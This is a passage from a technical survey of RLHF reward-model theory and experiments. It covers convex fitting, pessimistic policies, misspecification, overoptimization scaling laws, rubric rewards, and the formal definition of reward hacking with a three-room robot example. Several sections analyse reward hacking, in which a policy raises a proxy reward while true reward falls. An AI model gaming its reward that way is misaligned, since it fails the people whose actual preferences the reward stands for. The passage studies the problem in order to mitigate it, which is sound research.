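A and B differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 votes between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight. The first weight depends on the single vote between B and C. B's reward is 1 lower than C's, but B still wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If B wins, the first weight has no finite optimum, as with any unanimous pair, so it grows until it reaches the norm bound.

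The greedy policy always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. After the upset it gives A, or B if the second weight is negative, and both are at least 1 worse than D. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 for large n. The theorem gives a more conservative figure of 0.1 for every n > 1. One step of its published proof requires n > 500, but the result also holds for smaller n. For those n, the first weight can fail to be positive after an upset only if A wins so many of its votes that the second weight uses up the norm bound, and the probability of this is at most about 2%.

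This is consistent with the estimation bound. After the upset, the first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one comparison in n varies that feature, so the error measured by S is about 2.36/√n, or 0.024 at n = 10,000. A developer who tested the reward model on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions would find almost no error.

The example is artificial in that the number of votes between B and C stays at one while n grows. If even 1% of the votes compared B with C, the greedy policy would eventually settle on D. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound also suggests which pair to ask about next, the one whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover least. In this example, that would mean comparing A or B with C or D.

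### Pessimism and its reference point

If new comparisons are not available, the developer can change how the policy uses the fitted reward. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues first forms the set of all weights whose distance from ŵ, measured by S, is at most f, the right-hand side of the estimation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains w*. It then scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it, and returns the policy with the highest score. For a policy π with average feature vector φ_π, the score has a closed form:

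ŵ · (φ_π − v) − f · √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ_π − v) )

The second term penalizes poor coverage. The vector v is a reference point, needed because comparisons only give information about differences. If S has no inverse, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it and enlarges f to match.

In the example, if v is the features of C, which are all zero, the square root is about 1 for D and about √n for A and B. If f shrinks like c/√n for a constant c, the penalty on D disappears as n grows, while the penalty on A and B stays near c. If c exceeds 1.46, A and B can never win, even after the upset.

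The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

f · √( (φ_* − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ_* − v) )

where φ_* is the average feature vector of the best policy. The argument is short. If w* is in the set, no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to v. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best policy, and the best policy's score falls short of its true value by at most twice its own penalty. So the data only has to cover the best policy. The greedy policy has no such protection, since its fitted reward may be far above its true reward exactly where coverage is poor. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when the data covers the best policy to a given degree, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

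However, the constants imply that a very large sample is needed. In the example γ is about 1/288, so even with the constant C set to 1 and δ = 0.05, c would be about 700, and option D would not overtake option C until n reached roughly 50 million. Until then the algorithm would return option C, which is safe and has a loss of only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The greedy policy stayed bad while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, so a penalty far smaller than these constants imply can work.

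The choice of v matters more than the constants. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B because it appears in every comparison. Measured from B, A is well covered, while C and D carry the penalty that never shrinks. With a large c the algorithm then returns A or B every time, even when C won its vote, and so does worse than the greedy policy. The theorem still holds, but its bound is useless because D is poorly covered when measured from B. One vote can't establish which pair of responses is better, so the pessimistic algorithm chooses from whichever pair contains the reference point.

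The algorithm doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where the set of plausible weights has no simple shape. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF has a similar effect. The penalty works this way when the overrated responses are rare, like the 800-word answers in the earlier example. In the four-response example, the overrated responses are common. A reference policy that had produced those comparisons would mostly give A and B, and the penalty would keep the trained policy close to that behavior.

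### When no weight is right

All of these guarantees hold only if a w* exists. Suppose one prompt has three responses, low, middle and high, with a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, so the middle response is best. The fitted reward is w times the feature. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the middle response can never have the strictly highest fitted reward, whatever the data.

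Whether the fitted model ranks high or low first depends on how often annotators compare each pair. They prefer middle to low with probability σ(2), or 88%, and high to middle with probability σ(−1), or 27%. The feature differs by 1 in both pairs, so the model must give the response with the larger feature the same probability of winning, σ(w), in each. The unique optimum is the w for which σ(w) equals the average of the two preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair is compared. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the average is 57% and w = 0.30, which ranks high first. If they compare middle with high three times as often, the average is 42% and w = −0.31, which ranks low first.

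| Share of comparisons that are middle against high | Fitted weight | Winning response | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.98 | high | 1 |
| 50% | 0.30 | high | 1 |
| 75% | −0.31 | low | 0 |
| 90% | −0.71 | low | 0 |

The weight changes sign at a share of about 62%. The table assumes unlimited votes, so none of its results are due to chance. Adding the missing pair doesn't correct the fit either. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the weight is 0.43 and the high response gets the highest reward.

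The general reason is visible in the condition for the optimum. Let q_i be the share of comparisons that pair i receives, z_i its feature difference and p_i the true probability that its first response wins. At the optimum,

Σ q_i (σ(w · z_i) − p_i) z_i = 0

If the true reward is linear, the true weights make every bracket zero, and the shares q_i don't affect the answer as long as the pairs cover every direction. If the true reward is not linear, the errors can only cancel one another, and how they cancel depends on the q_i, so the fit is the best approximation for one particular mix of pairs. DPO's fit depends on the mix in the same way when its policy class is too small.

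The dependence carries over to policy training. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so the average true reward is 1. With w = 0.30, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward to 1.15 at β = 0.3, but weakening it further lowers the reward back towards 1. With w = −0.31, any amount of optimization lowers the true reward, which falls towards 0 as the penalty weakens. The share of the best response never rises above a third in either case.

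Pessimism does not protect against this error. Its penalty accounts for noise in the votes and assumes that some weights in the class are correct. As votes accumulate, the set of plausible weights shrinks around 0.30 or −0.31, and the penalty disappears.

A developer could notice the problem by checking the predictions pair by pair, since the model predicts 57% for both pairs when the observed rates are 88% and 27%. Once the developer knows what is missing, the repair is easy. If the square of the feature is added as a second feature, weights of 3.5 and −1.5 reproduce all three rewards. The loss is still convex with a unique optimum, which is now correct for any mix that includes both pairs. Finding the missing feature is much harder when there are thousands of features and no list of true rewards.

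### Log loss and ranking errors

For some purposes, the model only needs to score the preferred response higher, and the exact probabilities don't matter. The ranking error is the share of votes for which it doesn't. Minimizing this error is computationally hard because it jumps as the weights change, so developers minimize the log loss as a convex substitute, or surrogate.

In a restricted class of reward models, the model with the lowest log loss may not have the lowest ranking error. Suppose that in 90% of comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the only feature, and people prefer the larger value 60% of the time. In the other 10% they differ by 5, and people prefer the smaller value 95% of the time. Any positive weight gives a ranking error of 45.5%, and any negative weight gives 54.5%. But the log loss is lowest at a weight of about −0.17. With a positive weight, the model would make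 confident wrong predictions on most of the widely separated pairs, and these would add more to the log loss than better predictions on the close pairs would remove.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study when a low surrogate loss does ensure a low ranking error within a given class. Their main tool is the minimizability gap. This is the difference between the lowest expected loss that a single reward function in the class can achieve and the average of the lowest losses achievable on each pair separately. In the three-response example with equal shares, the best single weight has a log loss of 0.68. Choosing a separate weight for each pair would give 0.47, so the gap is 0.21. The guarantees they look for have the form

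excess ranking error + its gap ≤ Γ(excess log loss + its gap)

where "excess" means above the best in the class and Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. A perfect solver removes the excess log loss but leaves the gap, so the right-hand side needn't be small. Mohri and Zhong show that the gap for the log loss is zero if people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is in the class. In that case the exact minimizer also ranks every compared pair correctly, ties aside.

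In practice a solver only comes close to the minimum, and a reward with nearly minimal loss may still fail to rank pairs correctly. Mohri and Zhong consider any class of rewards that can rank each pair either way, contains the constant reward zero, and, for every ε > 0, has some pair of responses that no member separates by more than ε. For such a class, no useful Γ works for all data. Their proof uses a single pair that the class can barely separate, where everyone prefers the same response. The zero reward has a log loss of 0.693 on this pair and fails to rank it, while the best member ranks it correctly with only slightly lower loss. They have neural networks in mind, but a linear reward with a norm bound has the same property whenever two responses can have almost identical features.

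The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, driving the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error high, but in the proof the loss stays near 0.693 and only the excess loss is close to zero. The ranking error also counts mistakes on near-synonyms, which may do little harm, as heavily as ranking a terrible answer above a good one. Mohri and Zhong show that the problem goes away on a finite set of pairs with unanimous votes, if the class can rank all the pairs correctly and scale its scores up without limit.

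The positive result requires a margin. Suppose every reward function in the class separates every pair by at least m, and for each pair the class contains functions that separate it by exactly m in each direction. Then the sum of the excess ranking error and its gap is at most 1/m times the sum of the excess log loss and its gap. No linear class meets this condition, because it contains the zero weight vector, which gives every item the same score. A penalty that pushes scores apart doesn't help keep the problem convex, because it has to be highest when the two scores are equal and lower on either side, which no convex function can be.

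A shifted loss, log(1 + e^(m − t)) for a reward gap t, remains convex and favors widening the gap until the winner leads by more than m. It also adds an error term that measures how far the class is from achieving the margin. If the class cannot produce gaps larger than some K < m, this term stays positive even when the class can rank every pair correctly. Mohri and Zhong therefore scale the margin with the difference in meaning between the two responses. When they tested this on DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranking accuracy rose from 77% to 79% on clearly distinct pairs and from 59% to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth. This is evidence that margins help large networks, which have far more capacity to separate responses than a short weighted sum does.

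### Generalizing from training prompts to new ones

The bounds of Zhu and colleagues apply to fitting a reward and then choosing the policy exactly. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy training itself in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward is linear in bounded features and that the training algorithm can look up the true reward of any response, so there are no annotators and no reward model to fit. They study how well a policy trained on a limited number of prompts, n, does on new ones.

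The policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(w · φ). The usual objective with a KL penalty is not concave in w, so gradient methods might in principle get stuck. They don't, because (with β set to 1) the gradient is

V(w)(w* − w)

where V(w) is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero only if w and w* differ in directions where the responses to each training prompt all have the same features. Such differences have no effect on the policy for those prompts. Every point where training can stop is therefore optimal on the training prompts.

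Responses to a new prompt may differ in those directions. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every possible feature vector lies within a distance of order 1/n of the directions the training prompts cover. Their theorem bounds the gap to the best policy by a term of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features, but its constant depends on the smallest nonzero variance in V(w), which can be tiny if the policy nearly always gives the same response. Gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach the same rate, and stochastic gradient ascent needs about n⁴. For 1,000 prompts, that is about a million steps and a trillion steps, respectively. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted dependence on n.

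Training the policy directly on the true reward removes the failures described above. In the three-response example with β = 1, this gives a weight of 0.33, regardless of which pairs people compared, and the true reward improves from 1 to 1.09. The middle response still can't become the most likely one, but training can no longer push the policy toward the worst one. The theorem thus explains why a policy can generalize from few prompts once the reward is right, but it doesn't explain how the reward came to be right. Li and colleagues warn that relying on such guarantees in safety-critical uses without allowing for misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

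### Decisions over several steps

When an agent acts over H steps, Zhu and colleagues have annotators compare whole trajectories and represent each trajectory by the sum of its steps' features. The log loss is still convex in the weights, and the estimation bound has the same form. However, the reward gap between two trajectories can be H times as large, so the curvature bound γ shrinks exponentially with H. Their pessimistic policy also requires known transition probabilities, because the algorithm has to work out which states each policy would visit.

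Most methods for such problems learn a value function, which gives the expected future reward after taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. A linear model that fits the reward may not fit the value function, because the value also depends on how the environment behaves. Suppose the state is a number x, the next state is always x², and the reward at each step equals the state. Over two steps the value is x + x², which no multiple of x can match.

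Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, set out what a learner needs if it has only a fixed dataset of trajectories and one judgment about each trajectory or pair. Their method fits a reward and a value function together and evaluates policies pessimistically. It requires three things of the classes being fitted:

- The reward class contains the true reward.
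- For every policy under consideration, the value class contains a function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value now equals the immediate reward plus the expected value at the next step.
- For every such policy, every candidate reward and every function f in the value class, the class also contains a close approximation to the candidate reward plus the expected value of f at the next step.

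The third condition, completeness, is the most unusual because adding a function to the value class can violate it. The class must then also contain what the Bellman equation produces from the new function. Adding functions to a reward class, by contrast, can only reduce its misspecification.

If these conditions hold and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss relative to the best policy is at most of order H²√(C/n) for n comparisons, times constants that depend on the choice model. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contains that action in that state. If the second or third condition holds only up to a squared error ε, the bound gains a term of order √(HCε). More data does not reduce this term, and poor coverage makes it larger.

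The result also depends on the goal being a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie show that some problems require on the order of 2^H trajectories if a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds and the data records only that final outcome. This holds even when the environment is deterministic and C is at most 2, because almost all the recorded trajectories are failures, with no information about which step went wrong.

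## Fourteen coefficients against a full network: tests of overoptimization

The theorems so far take the features as given, but in practice a developer has to choose them and find a way to compute them. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model compute a short list of named features and then fitted only fourteen weights. Their reward models resisted overoptimization better than a fully trained network. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had earlier found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that larger reward models can withstand more optimization. The two results are mostly compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because the experiments shrank different parts of the reward model.

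### A reward built from fourteen named features

To score a response, Go and colleagues ask a language model thirteen questions about it, one at a time. The questions cover qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance, readability and repetition, and the model answers each with a number from 1 to 10. The length of the response is the fourteenth feature. The weights come from the convex fit described earlier, with a penalty on large weights.

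Go and colleagues used two language models as scorers, GPT-3.5 and the open, 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. As a baseline, they trained a standard reward model by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL itself on the same comparisons. They took 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between an AI assistant's replies, and SHP contains people's preferences among human-written replies to online posts.

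They optimized by best-of-n sampling, generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. This doesn't train the policy, but a larger n optimizes the learned reward more strongly. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256.

To test how much the reward depends on the particular comparisons in the data, Go and colleagues fitted two reward models, A and B, to separate halves of 10,000 comparisons, then used A to pick the best of up to 256 responses. If A's scores reflect chance patterns in its half, B will score the picked responses lower than A does. This gap was much smaller for the fourteen-feature models than for the fine-tuned networks, and it was already stable with about 500 comparisons per half.

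This experiment measures estimation error but can't detect misspecification, because the models fitted to the two halves use the same features and so leave out the same things. In the word-count example, both models would agree with each other and be wrong about the 800-word answer.

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward, so Go and colleagues adopted a design from Gao and colleagues in which a "gold" reward model stands in for people. The gold model labels the comparisons, developers fit proxy reward models to those labels, and the gold model then scores the responses that the proxies select. For the features scored by Flan-T5-XL, the rank correlation between average proxy reward and average gold reward, as n increased, was 0.93 on both datasets. For the fine-tuned network it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP, so on SHP a rise in proxy reward was almost no help in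 predicting whether the gold reward rose.

Finally, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with one picked at random from the same 16. The table gives the share of comparisons that the selected response won, with standard errors where Go and colleagues ran repeated trials.

| Reward model that selected the response | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
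| 14 features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 ± 0.034 | 0.580 ± 0.045 |
| Helpfulness score alone, from Flan-T5-XL | 0.707 ± 0.030 | not reported |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 ± 0.030 | 0.564 ± 0.037 |
| Another network, fine-tuned on more data | 0.829 ± 0.050 | 0.619 ± 0.060 |

With the same base model, the fourteen features beat the fine-tuned network by 0.154 on HH-RLHF, more than three standard errors. On SHP the difference is 0.016, well within the noise.

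### What caused the gain

The fourteen-feature model has few coefficients and a convex fit, and its features are scores from a language model that already contain some information about quality. The fine-tuned network differs in all three respects. The table suggests that most of the gain came from the features. When helpfulness is the only feature, only the sign of its weight matters, since any positive weight selects the same response. Yet this score alone achieved about three quarters of the gain on HH-RLHF. The other thirteen features added 0.035, about one standard error. Replacing Flan-T5-XL with GPT-3.5 as the scorer added another 0.068, with the same number of coefficients and the same convex fit, although GPT-3.5 had only one trial.

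The last row suggests that the fine-tuned network mainly lacked data. The network in that row has far more than fourteen trainable weights and a non-convex loss, yet it did at least as well on HH-RLHF as any of the feature models. Go and colleagues similarly suggest that 20,000 comparisons may be too few to fine-tune a robust reward model, while a prompted language model draws on its pretraining.

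Three further fits would separate the causes, each followed by the same best-of-n test against a gold model:

- A small neural network fitted to the same fourteen scores would show the effect of using few coefficients.
- A linear reward fitted to the hidden layer of Flan-T5-XL, in place of its answers to the questions, would show the effect of the features.
- The same weighted sum with each weight written as a product of two parameters would show the effect of convexity, since it can represent the same rewards but its loss is not convex. With only fourteen features, an ordinary solver would probably find the same weights either way.

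Go and colleagues report none of these. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) has the nearest published test, comparing a linear reward on frozen features with full fine-tuning of the same model, using 8,000 comparisons. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the frozen version was 62.2% accurate and the fully fine-tuned version 66.1%. On two other datasets, the frozen version scored 68.8% against 65.1%, and 67.6% against 67.7%. The paper's explanation is that full fine-tuning starts with a random final layer, whose early errors distort the pretrained features. With enough data, full fine-tuning can overtake the frozen version.

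This test changes convexity and the number of trained weights together, and it measures accuracy, not reward hacking. A third version, which trained all the weights while regularizing the hidden states, had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Its loss isn't convex, so protecting good features can improve accuracy without a convex loss.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on the number of coefficients. They replaced the handwritten questions with features that GPT-4o proposed after comparing texts from the dataset, then kept the features that best helped a second language model predict the original texts. As before, a language model scored each feature from 1 to 10 and a linear fit set the weights.

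| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 handwritten | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

More features made the fitted reward better at predicting people's choices but not at selecting responses. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised accuracy by 2 points but lowered the win rate by 13. The five-feature model also agreed best across separate halves of the SHP data. Since every row uses a convex fit, convexity did not prevent the drop. These win rates have no standard errors, so small differences may be noise.

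Whatever the win rates, named features let a developer read the weights and spot possible problems before optimization starts. On HH-RLHF, with Flan-T5-XL as scorer, the weights for readability and relevance were −0.12 and −0.06. Most of the fourteen scores are positively correlated, so such weights may do little harm when all the scores rise together. But optimization can break these correlations, and then this reward would favor a less readable answer over an otherwise equal one.

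### Larger networks withstand more optimization

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its choices. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward. It rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

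best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The curve rises more steeply with a larger α and falls earlier with a larger β. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and has height βd. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

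The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. In a made-up example with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL and only had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

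They also show that random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose that the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise. If a response scores x above average on the proxy, its expected gold reward is above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This value is less than x, so the proxy overestimates the gold reward, but the value still increases with x. A fall in gold reward therefore requires another kind of error, such as one concentrated in the highest-scoring responses.

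These results are compatible with those of Go and colleagues. The smaller proxies that Gao and colleagues trained had fewer fitted weights but also poorer features. Go and colleagues reduced only the number of fitted weights and kept a model with billions of parameters to compute the features. When they tried smaller models for this, down to 80 million parameters, the win rate fell steadily. So in both experiments the reward was better when a more capable network computed its features. Go and colleagues also stopped at a KL of 4.5, so their experiments don't show what happens to a fourteen-feature reward under the stronger optimization that Gao and colleagues tested.

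Newer measurements also show that larger reward models help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which repeats preference collection and policy training over several rounds, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold reward than ones with 70 million. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers reward models that write their judgment as text. On writing tasks, their size strongly affected the trained policy's gold reward, and gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy. But a larger proxy did not remove the slow returns to data described earlier, which Aouad and colleagues found at all three sizes they tested.

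### Non-negative factors

Some newer designs restrict the form of the reward without making the fit convex. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compute a list of non-negative factors for each response. The reward is the sum of these factors, each multiplied by a non-negative weight shared by all responses. Prior distributions push most factors and weights towards zero, so only a few contribute to any one score.

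Non-negativity alone rules out very little here. Adding a constant to every reward does not change any prediction, and training adjusts the network that computes the factors, so even a single factor could in principle represent any bounded reward. Any benefit must come from the priors and the random variation the method adds to the factors during training.

With 40,000 comparisons and a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters, the non-negative reward model raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out data and from 70.3% to 83.6% on a dataset from another source. On pairs in which the worse response had been deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In a best-of-n test against a gold model, the ordinary reward model showed reward hacking as KL divergence grew, while the non-negative one continued to track the gold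 reward.

The evidence from full policy training is weaker. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the untrained one in 22%, but this comparison doesn't show that the new reward resists hacking better than an ordinary one. Duan and colleagues also report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies on eight standard benchmarks, but the individual scores in the same table give average gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2.

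### Errors among the best responses

A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it will behave under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how good the trained policy would be. Reward models that reasoned before judging scored higher on fixed tests but usually produced worse policies.

One reason is that optimization makes some errors matter much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a case in which the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learned reward has the same spread but may give its values to the wrong responses. Let f be the function that turns a response's true reward into its learned reward. The formula for the optimal policy gives a response with learned reward u a weight proportional to e^(u/β),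 so the average true reward after training is

∫ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

The exponential gives the most weight to errors at high values of u. The KL divergence depends on β but not on f, so a reward with errors moves the policy just as far as a correct one.

Now take two faulty rewards. One reverses the order of the worse half of the responses and is otherwise correct, and the other reverses the order of the better half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, so an accuracy test could not tell them apart. The formula gives these true rewards after training:

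| Penalty β | KL | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The policy soon stops giving the worse responses, so errors among them no longer matter. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors among the better responses.

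The reference policy rarely produces the best responses, so data on them is hard to collect. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their responses may learn to recognize superficial signs of the stronger model. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this with rubrics. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a smaller model checks which criteria a response meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This reward is linear, but its weights aren't fitted to comparisons, so convexity doesn't matter here.

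To sharpen a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two responses to the same prompt and adds criteria that distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics sharpened on different responses by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on health questions. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger Qwen3 model of the same size. The accuracy figures cover a general sample of prompts and count ties as errors, so a figure below 50% needn't be worse than chance.

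| Responses used to sharpen the rubric | Accuracy on better responses | Accuracy on worse responses | Win rate of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs from various strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison. The pair from the stronger model led to lower accuracy on worse responses but higher accuracy on better ones, and it produced the better policy. In longer training runs, the win rate under the unsharpened rubric peaked early and dropped quickly, while under the rubric in the last row it didn't drop until late in training. All the policies were trained on rubrics, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim about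 accuracy on the best responses than for choosing rubrics over neural reward models.

### Rewards that barely separate responses

A rubric with a few yes-or-no criteria will often give two good responses the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy training is slow when a reward gives almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if the reward ranks every response correctly.

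The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising the logit of response y changes the average reward at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The squares of these rates add up to at most the variance of the reward under the policy, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). When the variance is small, the gradient is therefore small in every direction. Razin and colleagues show that, for language models in general, the gradient also can't grow quickly from there. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum time. The result holds for both the learned and the true reward.

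Developers usually rescale rewards before training, which fixes the problem if all the scores are too close together. Rescaling doesn't help if a few rare responses take up most of the range and the common ones have similar scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, training on a reward with perfect ranking accuracy can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly. But a reward that ranks almost every pair incorrectly can improve the policy quickly if it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

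They tested this on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained the policy on five learned rewards, on the true reward, and on a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but gave the responses closer scores. This last reward had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate learned rewards did. Across the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

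For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. But in longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may start to fall. High variance also does not help if the ranking is poor. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but did not produce the highest true reward.

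This does not affect best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal. Go and colleagues and Bravansky and colleagues used best-of-n in all their tests, which therefore don't show how fast a policy would learn from a few scores between 1 and 10. That speed would also depend on the policy, because a reward may separate one policy's usual responses well and another's hardly at all. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models changed from one policy to the next.

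## Leaving things out of the reward: when a simpler proxy is safe

A reward with a few named features ignores most of what people value in an answer. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues show that optimizing such a proxy is almost never guaranteed to be harmless for policies that choose at random, as language models do. This holds for neural networks as well as weighted sums. Weaker guarantees are possible if the developer limits how far the policy moves and knows roughly how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

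### A robot that cleans three rooms

A proxy is unhackable on a given set of policies if raising its expected value never lowers the expected true reward. That is, no policy in the set has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. The definition makes no assumption about the path that training takes, so it covers every pair in the set.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy's value is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

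| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Unhackable? | Pair that the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | no | attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | no | attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the three-room example, a proxy can safely leave out one room but not two. It can also ignore differences in value between the rooms, unless one room is worth more than the other two together. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that the omitted details together must not matter more than any single detail the proxy keeps. They found no simpler way to check this than comparing sets of rooms.

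### Why random policies make the condition so strict

The proxy in the first row of the table is no longer safe once the robot can randomize. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If it instead cleans the attic and the bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the other days, its average proxy reward rises to 1.2 while its average true reward falls to 1.2.

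The general reason is geometric. A policy can be described by the probability that it cleans each of the three rooms, which makes it a point in a cube whose corners are the eight deterministic policies. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so policies with the same expected reward lie on a plane. At the center of the cube, the robot cleans each room half the time. One plane through the center contains the policies that match its true reward, and another contains those that match its proxy reward. If the planes differ, they divide the nearby policies into four wedges. Both rewards are higher than at the center in one wedge and lower in another, but in the other two wedges one reward is higher and the other is lower. For example, making the robot 1 percentage point more likely to clean the bedroom and 2 points less likely to clean the kitchen raises the proxy reward by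 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

These wedges disappear only if the two planes coincide. The proxy must then be a positive multiple of the true reward, since a negative multiple would reverse every comparison. The only other exception is a constant reward, which ranks no policy above another, so there is no comparison to reverse.

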